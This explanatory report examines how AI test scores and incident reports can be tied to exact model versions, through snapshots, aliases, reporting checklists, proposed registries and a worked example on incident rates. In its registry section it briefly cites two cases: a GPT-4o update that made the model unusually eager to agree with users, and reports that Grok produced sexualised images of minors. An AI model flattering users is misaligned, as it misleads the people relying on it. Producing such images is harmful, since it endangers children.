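# Tying AI evaluation results and incident reports to specific registered model versions

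## What a model version is and how results and incidents get attached to one

Published AI test scores and reports of harm from AI failures often name only a product or a family of models. Attribution means establishing which version of a model a score or harm came from. This takes work because companies keep changing their models without renaming them.

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI launched in May 2024, is a well-documented example. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three versions, dated 2024-05-13, 2024-08-06 and 2024-11-20. Software developers send requests to them from their own programs through an API, and every request includes a model name. The name "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" selects the May version, while "gpt-4o" selects whichever version OpenAI has made the default. OpenAI announced in its *Reminder* (2024) to developers that the default would move from the May version to the August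 one on 2 October 2024. A researcher who ran the same program requesting "gpt-4o" on 1 October and again on 3 October therefore tested two different versions. The default is not necessarily the newest version, since OpenAI lists "gpt-4o" against the August version and not the November one.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, the name "GPT-4o" referred to yet another model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had put a new GPT-4o into ChatGPT a week before mentioning it, and that this model was different from the August API version. Developers could reach the ChatGPT model as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which the programmer Simon Willison considered risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. The shutdown dates below come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, its *Deprecations*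 page and a later OpenAI list.

| Name | What it stood for | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | One fixed version | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | One fixed version | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | One fixed version | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o | The May version until 2 October 2024, then the August version | 14 January 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Whatever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was using | 17 February 2026 |
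| "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | A product label over a changing model | 13 February 2026 |

### Weights, snapshots, aliases and deployed systems

The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, a small model that anyone can download, has 3.8 billion of them. Further training changes these numbers and so produces a different model, even if the developer keeps the same name.

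Weights can also change without any training. Quantization means storing each weight at lower precision, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster. For example, 3.8 billion weights take up about 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.9 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round the weights, and the rounded model does not compute quite the same thing as the original. Microsoft offers Phi-3-mini in 16-bit and 4-bit form, and it made the 4-bit files by more than one method, so "the 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini" could refer to more than one set of weights. One method rounds each weight to the nearest level, while another first rescales the weights that matter most to the output.

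A snapshot is one fixed set of weights that a provider offers under a dated or numbered name. Here, "model version" means the particular snapshot that somebody tested or used. Outsiders don't see a hosted model's weights, so the snapshot's name is the most specific label they have. A name's form doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot whose weights will not change. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra" under snapshots.

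Developers post downloadable models in repositories on sites such as Hugging Face, where each saved change is a commit with its own id. In June 2024 Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini further and put the new weights in the same repository under the same name. The model's score on producing output in JSON, a structured data format, rose from 11.5 to 52.3. Users who request the model by name now get the new weights, and must supply the earlier commit id to get the original. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model ambiguity" for papers that omit details of this kind, and asks authors to state the snapshot or commit and, for downloadable models, the quantization level.

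An alias, such as plain "gpt-4o", is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. Providers repoint some aliases rarely and with notice, but others are meant to be repointed. For example, "chat-latest" follows the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI repointed it on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, according to the company's *Changelog*. OpenAI confusingly calls "chat-latest" a snapshot in the same entries where it warns that the underlying snapshot will change regularly.

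Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. The provider puts them inside a deployed system, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), filters on requests and answers, tools such as web search, a router that chooses among models, and serving software that picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a resulting "credit assignment problem". A system with a calculator does arithmetic better than its language model would alone, and an outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell how much of the performance comes from the model.

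Any of these parts can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model ID but warns that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names, and outsiders cannot tell from the notice whether the fault was in the weights or in the software around them.

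### Evaluation records and incident records

An evaluation record is a published test result with the details readers need to interpret it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for these records and presents more than 200,000 results in it, collected from papers, test logs and leaderboards (public rankings of models). A full record covers who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, which settings they used and how they computed the score. It can also include the individual questions and answers. The settings are needed because the same weights can score differently under different settings or test software.

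The model's developer or an outsider may have run the test, and someone else may have written the record. Much of the collection consists of scores that contributors copied from papers and leaderboards, and a contributor copying from a paper knows only what the paper says about the version. The format allows for this by requiring few fields. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a related proposal, reproduces the field list. A contributor must give the model's name as it appears in the source and an identifier made up of developer and model, so an entry for "openai/gpt-4o" is valid. The hosting platform and the version of the serving software are optional.

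The date of a test can help identify the model version. If a reader knows that a test of "gpt-4o" took place in September 2024, OpenAI's announcement is enough to identify the May snapshot. But in the format of Batzner and colleagues, the test date is optional, and the required date is when somebody created the record, which could be years later. Complete logs can also identify the version. The project's converter for Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can use model information saved with the answers to change "gpt-4o-mini" to "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

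An incident record describes a harm or near harm involving AI. Some records are reports that companies file with authorities, and others are entries in public databases, which editors compile largely from press coverage. Editors at the AI Incident Database, one such database, write a short neutral description and record the date, the system's developer, the deployer who operated it, the people harmed and the systems implicated. Under the database's editorial guide, they identify those systems by general class and, "when known", by product or model name, and "ChatGPT" is an acceptable name.

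Editors record the date of the event if they can establish it and use the publication date only as a last resort. For a model behind an alias, the publication date could link the incident to a later snapshot than the one involved. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and the technical details of the systems is unavoidable. The victim of an incident, or the journalist who wrote about it, may have seen only a product's logo, whereas a tester can look up the model name they typed into a program.

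### Registries, hashes and commitments

A registry is a list in which an organisation assigns each entry a unique and lasting code. Publishers use one for journal articles, so a DOI leads to the same article even after the journal has moved its website. A registry identifier for a model would belong to one model version and lead to an entry describing it. The main difference from a provider's own name is that the registry's rules would forbid anyone to move the identifier to another version, whereas OpenAI can point "gpt-4o" to any version it likes. Batzner and colleagues give every record a unique code, but it identifies the test run, not the model.

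A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Git, the version-control software that Hugging Face repositories use, computes its commit ids this way. The id of the original Phi-3-mini is a string of 40 characters beginning "ff07dc01". Git computes the id from the whole repository and its history, so correcting a typo in the model's description would produce a new id even though the weights hadn't changed. A hash of the weight files alone avoids that problem, but it can only show whether two files are identical. A lightly quantized copy and an unrelated model would both have different hashes from the original, and comparing the hashes wouldn't show which of the two is closely related to it.

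Checking a hash requires the file, and with closed models only the developer has it. A commitment partly solves this problem. The developer publishes a value computed from the weights and a secret random number, and can later show the weights and the number to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks whether the value matches. The public learns nothing about the weights in the meantime, and the developer cannot substitute other weights without the auditor noticing. The random number prevents someone with a leaked copy from confirming what it is by hashing it. On its own, a commitment identifies the weights used to compute the published value, but it does not establish that those weights produced a given test score or were running on the day of an incident.

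### Repeating a test and answering for a harm

Attribution serves two purposes that require different information. One is reproducibility. Repeating a test requires the same weights, the same settings and any other parts of the deployed system that affected the result, and all of these must still be available. Michaelov and colleagues point out that research on a retired closed model can no longer be replicated. When OpenAI shuts down the last two GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun a GPT-4o test through the standard API, even if the exact version was recorded.

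According to Michaelov and colleagues, a provider could reduce the problem by letting users specify an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and assuring users that it is doing both. They knew of no provider that offered these things. Anthropic's policy on model IDs partly provides the first, but each ID has a retirement schedule, and customers have only Anthropic's assurance that the weights stay fixed.

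The other purpose is accountability, which means holding someone responsible for a harm. The product name is often enough to identify the developer, since OpenAI, for example, built every version of GPT-4o. The version matters when the dispute is about what the company did, such as whether it had tested the model that caused the harm or had already corrected the fault in a later snapshot. The old model doesn't have to be available for this, as long as somebody kept a log. A snapshot name is much less useful if the cause was a deployer's system prompt or a filter that someone had switched off. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, also found that having identifiable responsible parties did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

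There are four main views on the remedy. Some people think it is enough to require authors to state the version they tested. Others favour identifiers from a registry, which evaluations and incident reports could both cite. A third group wants cryptographic proof that a result came from particular weights, and a fourth wants records of the whole deployed system, because weights alone explain too little. The choice depends largely on how often evaluations and incident databases already identify the model, how much results vary between versions and within one, who can supply the version after an incident, and whether the law requires them to.

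## The case for requiring authors to state the version they tested

The simplest remedy is to require authors to state which version they tested. Many of them already know. A researcher who tests a model through an API has to name it in the code, and the response often includes the name of the snapshot that produced it. Copying that name into the paper takes one line. Journals already require details such as sample sizes, so they could require this one without a new institution or any help from AI companies. Each journal could start on its own.

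Authors are the best source for which version they tested. A reader who finds only "GPT-4o" in a published paper can do little more than guess the version from the dates, and the logs that would identify it may no longer exist. Even if a registry gave every version a code, authors would still have to include that code in their papers, so a registry would need a reporting rule too.

Two medical papers that used GPT-4o show how little extra effort it takes to state the version. *Evaluating large language model-generated brain MRI protocols*, which tested models on planning brain scans, identifies one model as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". It also reports that the researchers used OpenAI's official API on 6 February 2025 with the temperature at 0, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable next word each time. *Leveraging GPT-4o for Automated Extraction and Categorization of CAD-RADS Features*,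 a study of heart scan reports, mentions only the GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024, used through the API. That could mean the May snapshot or whichever snapshot the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to on the day of the test. The published code might show which name the researchers requested, but that wouldn't identify the snapshot if they requested the alias.

### What the guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have written several checklists for studies of language models. One of them, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is for studies that measure the models' accuracy in healthcare. It covers the model's name, version and manufacturer, the date of the queries, and settings such as temperature. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the checklist in the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, whose editor-in-chief was the lead author, and announced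 that the journal would ask authors, reviewers or both to use it.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) expanded the checklist in an update of the same title. Authors should now also state whether they used a chatbot website, an API or their own computers, and why. Park and colleagues warn that a website advertising "gpt-4o" could be running any of the three GPT-4o snapshots, so authors should give the exact date. Authors who run a model themselves should give the source of the weights, any modifications and, when available, the commit id. But authors need only give a version, "ideally" with minor version details, so someone who wrote only "GPT-4o" could arguably meet this requirement. Park and colleagues call the items a minimum but only encourage authors to report as many as possible.

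*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025) covers a wider range of medical research, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. One subitem covers how the researchers obtained the model's output, for example through code or an API, and the date a closed model produced it.

CHART is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed it in testing five chatbots with 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children. The paper names each model, such as "DeepSeek V4", and reports that the researchers used the standard public interfaces with default settings in Suzhou, China, from 10 to 15 May 2026. There are many more checklists. Researchers proposing *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, for studies of medical text summaries, compared it with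 six existing standards for medical AI.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter rules, using "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Authors must report the exact model version, the date of the study and every setting they chose that affects the output. They should also report the default settings, because providers can change them, and any checksum (such as a hash of the model file) or fingerprint. OpenAI's "system fingerprint", for example, identifies the software and hardware configuration behind a response, so a new fingerprint indicates that the configuration has changed.

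An earlier study by Angermeir and colleagues partly motivated the guidelines. They found 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the original results of any of the five. Stating the version would not have supplied the missing materials, so the guidelines also cover prompts, logs and the design of the system around the model.

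Companies have a further problem when they report on their own models, because they often test versions they never release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for how the reports published alongside new models should describe tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. At minimum, the company should state which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and whether each had the full set of safeguards. To get full credit, a company that didn't test the released version must also estimate how much its capabilities differ from those of the versions tested. Earlier snapshots are often less capable, so a reassuring score on one may not apply to the released model.

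| Item | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | Baltes and colleagues | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Expected, with the snapshot "ideally" | Required | Required, including how it relates to the released version |
| Date of test | Expected for closed models | Required | Not a separate item |
| Access route | Expected, with a reason | Advised, but required if timing matters to the results | Not a separate item |
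| Settings | Expected | Required if the authors chose them, advised if they are defaults | Prompting and sampling methods required, temperature needed for full credit |

### A complete citation and an inadequate one

A typical inadequate citation looks like this invented example:

> We tested GPT-4o (OpenAI) through the official API.

The following version, also invented, would cover what these guidelines ask about the identity of the model:

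> We tested GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023. On 3 and 4 March 2026, we requested the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from Leeds, UK, through OpenAI's API, which let us fix the version. The API returned the same snapshot name with every response. We set the temperature to 0 and left the other settings at the defaults listed in the supplement. We sent each question once, as a separate request, with no system prompt or tools. OpenAI offers this snapshot to all API customers, and we did not try to bypass its safeguards. The supplement lists the time, returned model name and system fingerprint for every response.

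Most of the extra length comes from the settings and safeguards. The second sentence contains nearly all the information needed to identify the version, and an author could add it to the inadequate citation in under a minute.

For a downloadable model, the citation can be shorter and more precise. Baltes and colleagues give the example "llama3.3, tag 70b-instruct-q8_0, checksum d5b5e1b84868" for a model run with the program Ollama. The tag gives the model's size and shows that its weights are stored at 8 bits. A reader with suitable hardware can download and run the same model with one command, and the checksum shows whether the files match.

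### Shared formats for evaluation results

A sentence in a methods section helps somebody who is reading one paper, but a researcher comparing thousands of results needs the same information in fixed fields. The format that Batzner and colleagues proposed has these fields for the model:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| name | The model's name as the source gives it | Yes |
| id | Developer and model, such as "openai/gpt-4o" | Yes |
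| developer | The organisation that provides the model | No |
| inference_platform | The service that ran the model | No |
| inference_engine | The software that ran a local copy, and its version | No |
| additional_details | Anything else | No |

The format has no separate field for a snapshot, commit or quantization level. Contributors can put the snapshot in the id, as the documentation does in its example for closed models, "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". But the software that validates new records also accepts the bare alias, because it checks for missing fields and wrong data types and cannot determine which snapshot somebody tested. Contributors can also record a checksum for the file of individual answers, but the format has no equivalent field for the model's weights.

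Because few fields are required, the format accepts existing results that a stricter one would exclude, but many records contain little information. Contributors omitted the platform or marked it unknown for about 98% of the results.

EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of comments on the format, includes a proposal to require contributors to state whether the tester used an API or a local copy, and to link to the weights if the model is downloadable. According to another comment, the test date is often unavailable for results copied from elsewhere. A stricter format would therefore work best for new results, where the tester can still look up the details.

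### Where authors' statements fall short

Authors can report only the version details that the provider discloses. *ChatGPT-5 versus other mainstream large language models* tested GPT-5 with questions about diabetic eye disease on the ChatGPT website, where a router chose between a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. Shi and colleagues could not confirm whether the DeepSeek interface was using the Pro version of the model, the Flash version or a router. Even an API may not offer a dated name. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives dated snapshots for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only "deepseek-reasoner" for DeepSeek-R1.

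Baltes and colleagues accept this limit and tell authors to report what is available and acknowledge what is missing. A stricter rule could discourage research on widely used products. *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models*, which tested chatbots on Japan's licensing exam for pharmacists, left out Microsoft Copilot partly because Microsoft did not disclose its current model or update history. Journals also cannot set rules for the people who report incidents, many of whom never saw a model name.

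Authors also write the same model's name in different ways. The 25 most frequently tested models in Batzner and colleagues' collection include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are separate entries too. Software can easily merge these spellings, but it can't recover a version that nobody recorded. The most common name in the collection is "GPT-4o", with 4,443 results, and none of the 25 names includes a snapshot date.

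Merging names can also hide differences between versions. *Evaluation Cards* describes a system for matching the names that different sources use for one model, with "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as its example. "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot, but the other two names could refer to a different one. Grouping all three makes the results easier to find, but readers may then mistake scores from different versions for scores from the same one.

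Dates in free text can also be ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an imaginary company that dates one version "1/11/2024", another "15/12/2024" and the public release "1/20/2025". The second date puts the day first and the third puts the month first, so "1/11/2024" could mean 1 November or 11 January.

The most serious weakness is that hardly anyone checks what authors write. The brain scan study gives unusually full details. It identifies one of its models as "deepseek-r1-0528" and reports testing it on 6 February 2025, but DeepSeek did not release that version until 28 May 2025. The name and the date can't both be right, so a reader can't tell whether the scores belong to the original R1 or to the May update.

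Reviewers could catch some of these errors, and they can ask for missing details. Baltes and colleagues advise them to treat a missing version as a minor revision and rarely to reject a paper over it. That should be enough to get the version added before publication. Outsiders can also check company reports after publication. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Such checks can establish whether a company named a version, but not whether that version was the one it tested.

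### How far access dates and logs help

Access dates make up for some missing version names, as with "gpt-4o", because OpenAI announced the switch between snapshots. But the date has to be precise. Shi and colleagues reported that ByteDance updated the model behind its Doubao chatbot on 15 May 2026, the last day of their testing. They hadn't recorded the time of each question, so they couldn't tell which answers, if any, came from the updated model.

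Researchers who use an API can record such details automatically. The software behind *The AI interviewer*, a study of how well models ask follow-up questions, logged when each request started and ended, but the article gives the test period only as late September to early October 2025. If journals also asked for the logs, readers could match each answer to the provider's announcements. A simple program could also compare a paper's dates with the models' release dates, which would have caught the DeepSeek error.

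The provider's response is better evidence of the version tested than the date is. When a researcher requests an alias and the provider returns the name of a snapshot, saving that name removes the ambiguity, and Batzner and colleagues' software already uses saved names in this way. Fingerprints are less informative because, as Baltes and colleagues point out, they reveal a change partway through a study but can't be used to restore the earlier configuration. The provider supplies both the name and the fingerprint, so readers can use a log to check that the author copied them correctly, but not that the provider ran the model it named.

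What a researcher can log also depends on how they access the model. Someone using a chatbot website usually gets no snapshot name or fingerprint to save. Park and colleagues recommend using an API for standalone medical questions, mainly to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, but an API also makes the version easier to record. However, parents who worry about vitamin D use the chatbot, with its hidden instructions and router, and Shi and colleagues chose their five services because the public uses them. Researchers in their position may have to choose between testing a version they can name and testing the product people use.

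## The case for identifiers issued by a registry

Readers of a paper that names "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" know which version its authors tested. Finding every test of that version, and every harm linked to it, is much harder, because other authors may have called it "GPT-4o" and a journalist may have called it "ChatGPT". Supporters of a registry want one organisation to give each model version a code that evaluators and people reporting incidents can quote, so that a single search finds both kinds of record.

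Computer security already has a similar system, CVE, which gives each publicly known security flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228. The number leads to a description of the flaw and the software versions that have it, so an administrator who knows which version a server runs can check whether the flaw affects it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that such a number lets people work out which software a warning is about, though it doesn't make the software secure. They argue that people likewise need to be able to work out which AI system a claim is about.

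Medicine offers another precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database listing each medical device's identifier, name, model and version, alongside a system that collects reports of harm (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024).

Ristea and Mavroudis give two examples of what happens without identifiers. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT unusually eager to agree with its users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the product was called "GPT-4o" throughout. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. If both versions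 had carried registry codes, regulators could have asked xAI for them.

### What the proposals cover

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a registry so that governments would know who was building the most powerful models. Developers would have to give it a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the weights or the data themselves. The requirement would apply above a threshold set slightly higher than GPT-4's capabilities. Neither developers nor customers could legally use an unregistered model above that threshold. The proposal doesn't mention incident reports or identifiers for individual versions, and the registry would receive test results only through the descriptions of models' capabilities.

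McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, proposed a more detailed design. Their registry would record the trade name of each model family, a unique name for each version, its release date, and whether it is on the market or recalled. Developers would also submit the results of their own tests, including answers to individual questions where possible. Officials would keep a public, searchable list and assign each registered model a unique identifier. It isn't entirely clear whether that identifier would belong to a version or a whole family.

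Incidents get much less attention. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials could match incidents to models, but they list this only as one possible later use. The registry might not hold any incident reports.

More recent work has focused on the problem and on other remedies. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies on how well they disclose changes after release and proposed rules for when a change should lead to disclosure or new tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports include the exact versions of the model and the system around it.

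| Proposal | What it covers | Test results | Incidents | Identifier for each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Large models, mostly in confidence | Only as "known capabilities" | No | No |
| McKernon and colleagues | Models, families and versions | Developers' own tests | Possible link to a separate database | A unique name, and possibly a registry code |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Changes to models and the systems around them | Yes | Not a focus | No registry |
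| Ristea and Mavroudis | The exact system that someone tested | Yes | As examples | From secure hardware or tests of behaviour, not a registry |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could still require a company to identify the model version behind a harm, but a government that regulates companies has less reason to build a registry of models.

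### The life of an identifier

The following example is invented. A developer called Alder is about to release a language model called Finch.

1. Alder registers the version before releasing it. The entry needs only a few facts, such as the developer, the model's name, the release date and the name that customers use to request it.
2. The registry issues the identifier MV-2041 and promises never to move it to another version or use it again.
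3. Alder passes the code on to users. The API returns it with every response, and the chatbot includes it in saved conversations.
4. In June, Alder trains Finch further. The registry issues MV-2058 for the new weights and links the two entries, so readers can see that MV-2058 replaced MV-2041.
5. A university that tested the original model quotes MV-2041 with its scores. A hospital that reports a dangerous answer copies the code from the saved conversation.
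6. Anyone can search for MV-2041, retrieve the university's scores and the hospital's report, and follow the link to the records for MV-2058.

Existing databases could keep the scores and reports and add the registry's identifiers, so the registry wouldn't have to store the data. Batzner and colleagues' format for evaluation results, for example, already has an optional field for additional details that could hold the identifier.

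The scheme would fail if users never saw the code. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers could display a unique identifier in their products to prove that a model is registered. A version-level code would also show users which version they had. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions another option, training models to give their name and version when a user asks. But a modified copy might still give the original's name, so a code that the software supplies would be more reliable.

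Some evaluators also need a code before a model's public release. An outside auditor may test a model weeks earlier and then want to know whether the developer released the same version. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, which could be too late for the auditor. Alder could instead register each candidate privately and publish the entry with the test results.

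OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 shows why registry identifiers would help. It gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, doesn't match either label to a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to use consistent labels throughout a report for the versions they tested, and registry codes could serve as those labels.

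Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier stable over a context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it leads to the same system every time anyone uses it within that context. They call a claim "bound" if its identifier leads to a system and is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim. OpenAI repointed "gpt-4o" in October 2024, so a correct finding about it from September would be unbound for a reader in November.

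MV-2041, like a DOI, would be stable only because an organisation had committed to maintaining it, whereas a hash is stable because of how software computes it. MV-2041 would also identify less than Ristea and Mavroudis want, since their definition of a system includes prompts, filters and serving software, and a registry of model versions would cover only the weights.

### Aliases, copies, withdrawals and corrections

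By the autumn, the registry might contain these entries for Finch:

| Identifier | Version | Link | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV-2041 | The original weights | Replaced by MV-2058 | Alder withdrew it in September, but a cloud company still offers it |
| MV-2058 | Finch after further training | Replaces MV-2041 | Available |
| MV-2103 | A bank's fine-tuned copy | Derived from MV-2058 | In use at the bank |
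| MV-2110 | A cloud company's 4-bit copy | Derived from MV-2041 | Available |

The alias "finch" has no code of its own because it doesn't refer to a single version. The registry would record that "finch" pointed to MV-2041 until 14 June and to MV-2058 afterwards, so someone who knew only the alias and the date of an incident could look up the version.

Such histories would fill a large gap. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months, and only two of the nine companies they examined published a central list matching aliases to snapshots. A history won't always identify a single version, because providers sometimes introduce a new version gradually or serve different versions to different customers. If Alder took a week to switch everyone over, an incident from that week could involve either version.

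The bank fine-tuned Finch, meaning it trained the model further for its own purposes, so its copy needs its own identifier and a link to its parent. A search could then show the bank's incidents next to Finch's without adding them to Finch's total. Adding them would be unfair to Alder if the bank's training had caused the problem. But if several descendants of MV-2058 had the same fault, the links would point investigators to the parent.

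The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with fields for versioned model names and for the model that a fine-tuned one came from. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes checking whether each name identifies a single model and whether a fine-tuned model's summary links to its parent's. But developers choose these names themselves, and nothing requires evaluators or incident reporters to use them.

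A registry also can't list copies that nobody registers. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it and pass it on, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that models circulate through channels from Hugging Face to dark-web forums. Developers can hide a watermark, a faint pattern, in the weights before release, which might help an investigator trace an unregistered copy to its registered parent but wouldn't show how the copy had been modified.

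When a developer withdraws a version, the registry has to keep its entry. If the registry deleted the entry for MV-2041, readers of every paper and incident report that cited that identifier could no longer use it to look up the version. Similarly, in 2016, the removal of the small package left-pad from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, broke thousands of programs that depended on it.

A model's registry entry may need a separate withdrawal date for each company that offers the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's command-r-03-2024, the gap was 338 days. An investigator who checked only Anthropic's date would wrongly rule out Claude 3 Haiku as the model in a July incident.

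The right way to correct a record depends on what was wrong. If Alder gave the wrong release date, the registry would correct the entry and keep the code, because the weights are the same. If the university discovered that it had tested MV-2058 instead of MV-2041, it would move its scores to MV-2058 and leave a visible note under MV-2041 for anyone who had already relied on the scores.

### What missing versions do to incident rates

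In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has used two versions of a model. Version A has had 3 incidents in 60 million conversations, and version B has had 9 in 20 million. If the incident reports name only the chatbot, readers can calculate only the pooled rate of 12 incidents in 80 million conversations, or 0.15 per million. B's actual rate is 0.45 per million, nine times A's rate of 0.05. The pooled rate therefore overstates A's rate by a factor of three and understates B's by the same factor.

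Now suppose that 2 of the 12 reports identify A, 4 identify B, and 6 don't identify the version. Depending on how many of the unidentified reports belong to each version, A could have had from 2 to 8 incidents and B from 4 to 10. A's rate is therefore between 0.033 and 0.133 per million, and B's is between 0.20 and 0.50.

| Unidentified incidents that involved A | A's rate per million | B's rate per million | B's rate divided by A's |
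|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 1 (the true number) | 0.050 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

B is worse in every row, by a factor of 1.5 to 15. A factor of 15 might justify withdrawing B immediately, but a factor of 1.5 could easily be chance. B has a quarter of the conversations, so if the versions were equally risky and incidents were independent, B would have 3 of the 12 incidents on average. It would have 4 or more about 35% of the time, but 9 or more only about 0.04% of the time. Six missing version names are therefore enough to make strong evidence against B look like a difference that could be chance.

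Splitting the unidentified incidents in the same proportions as the identified ones would give 2 more to A and 4 more to B, and a factor of 6 instead of the true 9. The error could be much larger in practice. If A ran mainly in the consumer app, where users can't see the version, and B ran mainly through the API, most of the unidentified incidents might involve A.

If more reports lacked a version, it might be impossible to tell which version was worse. For example, if only 3 incidents definitely involved B and the other 9 could all have involved A, both rates could be 0.15 per million.

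Identifiers alone aren't enough to calculate these rates, which also depend on the number of conversations. The developer knows that number, but the public usually doesn't. If A had had 20 million conversations and B 180 million, the same 3 and 9 incidents would make A's incident rate three times B's. McKernon and colleagues' list of information for the registry doesn't include usage figures, so a registry meant to support such comparisons would have to ask for them. People may also report more incidents for a version that has been in the news, and better identifiers wouldn't correct that.

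### Registration schemes in force

None of the three best-known government schemes appears to issue an identifier for each model version. The EU database covers AI systems for high-risk uses such as education and law enforcement, and McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024 as mainly a directory of contacts. China's filing numbers come from a registry of algorithms. Providers give it details such as their name, the field of use and a self-assessment, but McKernon and colleagues don't list a model version among these details. New York's new scheme, under the state's RAISE Act, registers developers.

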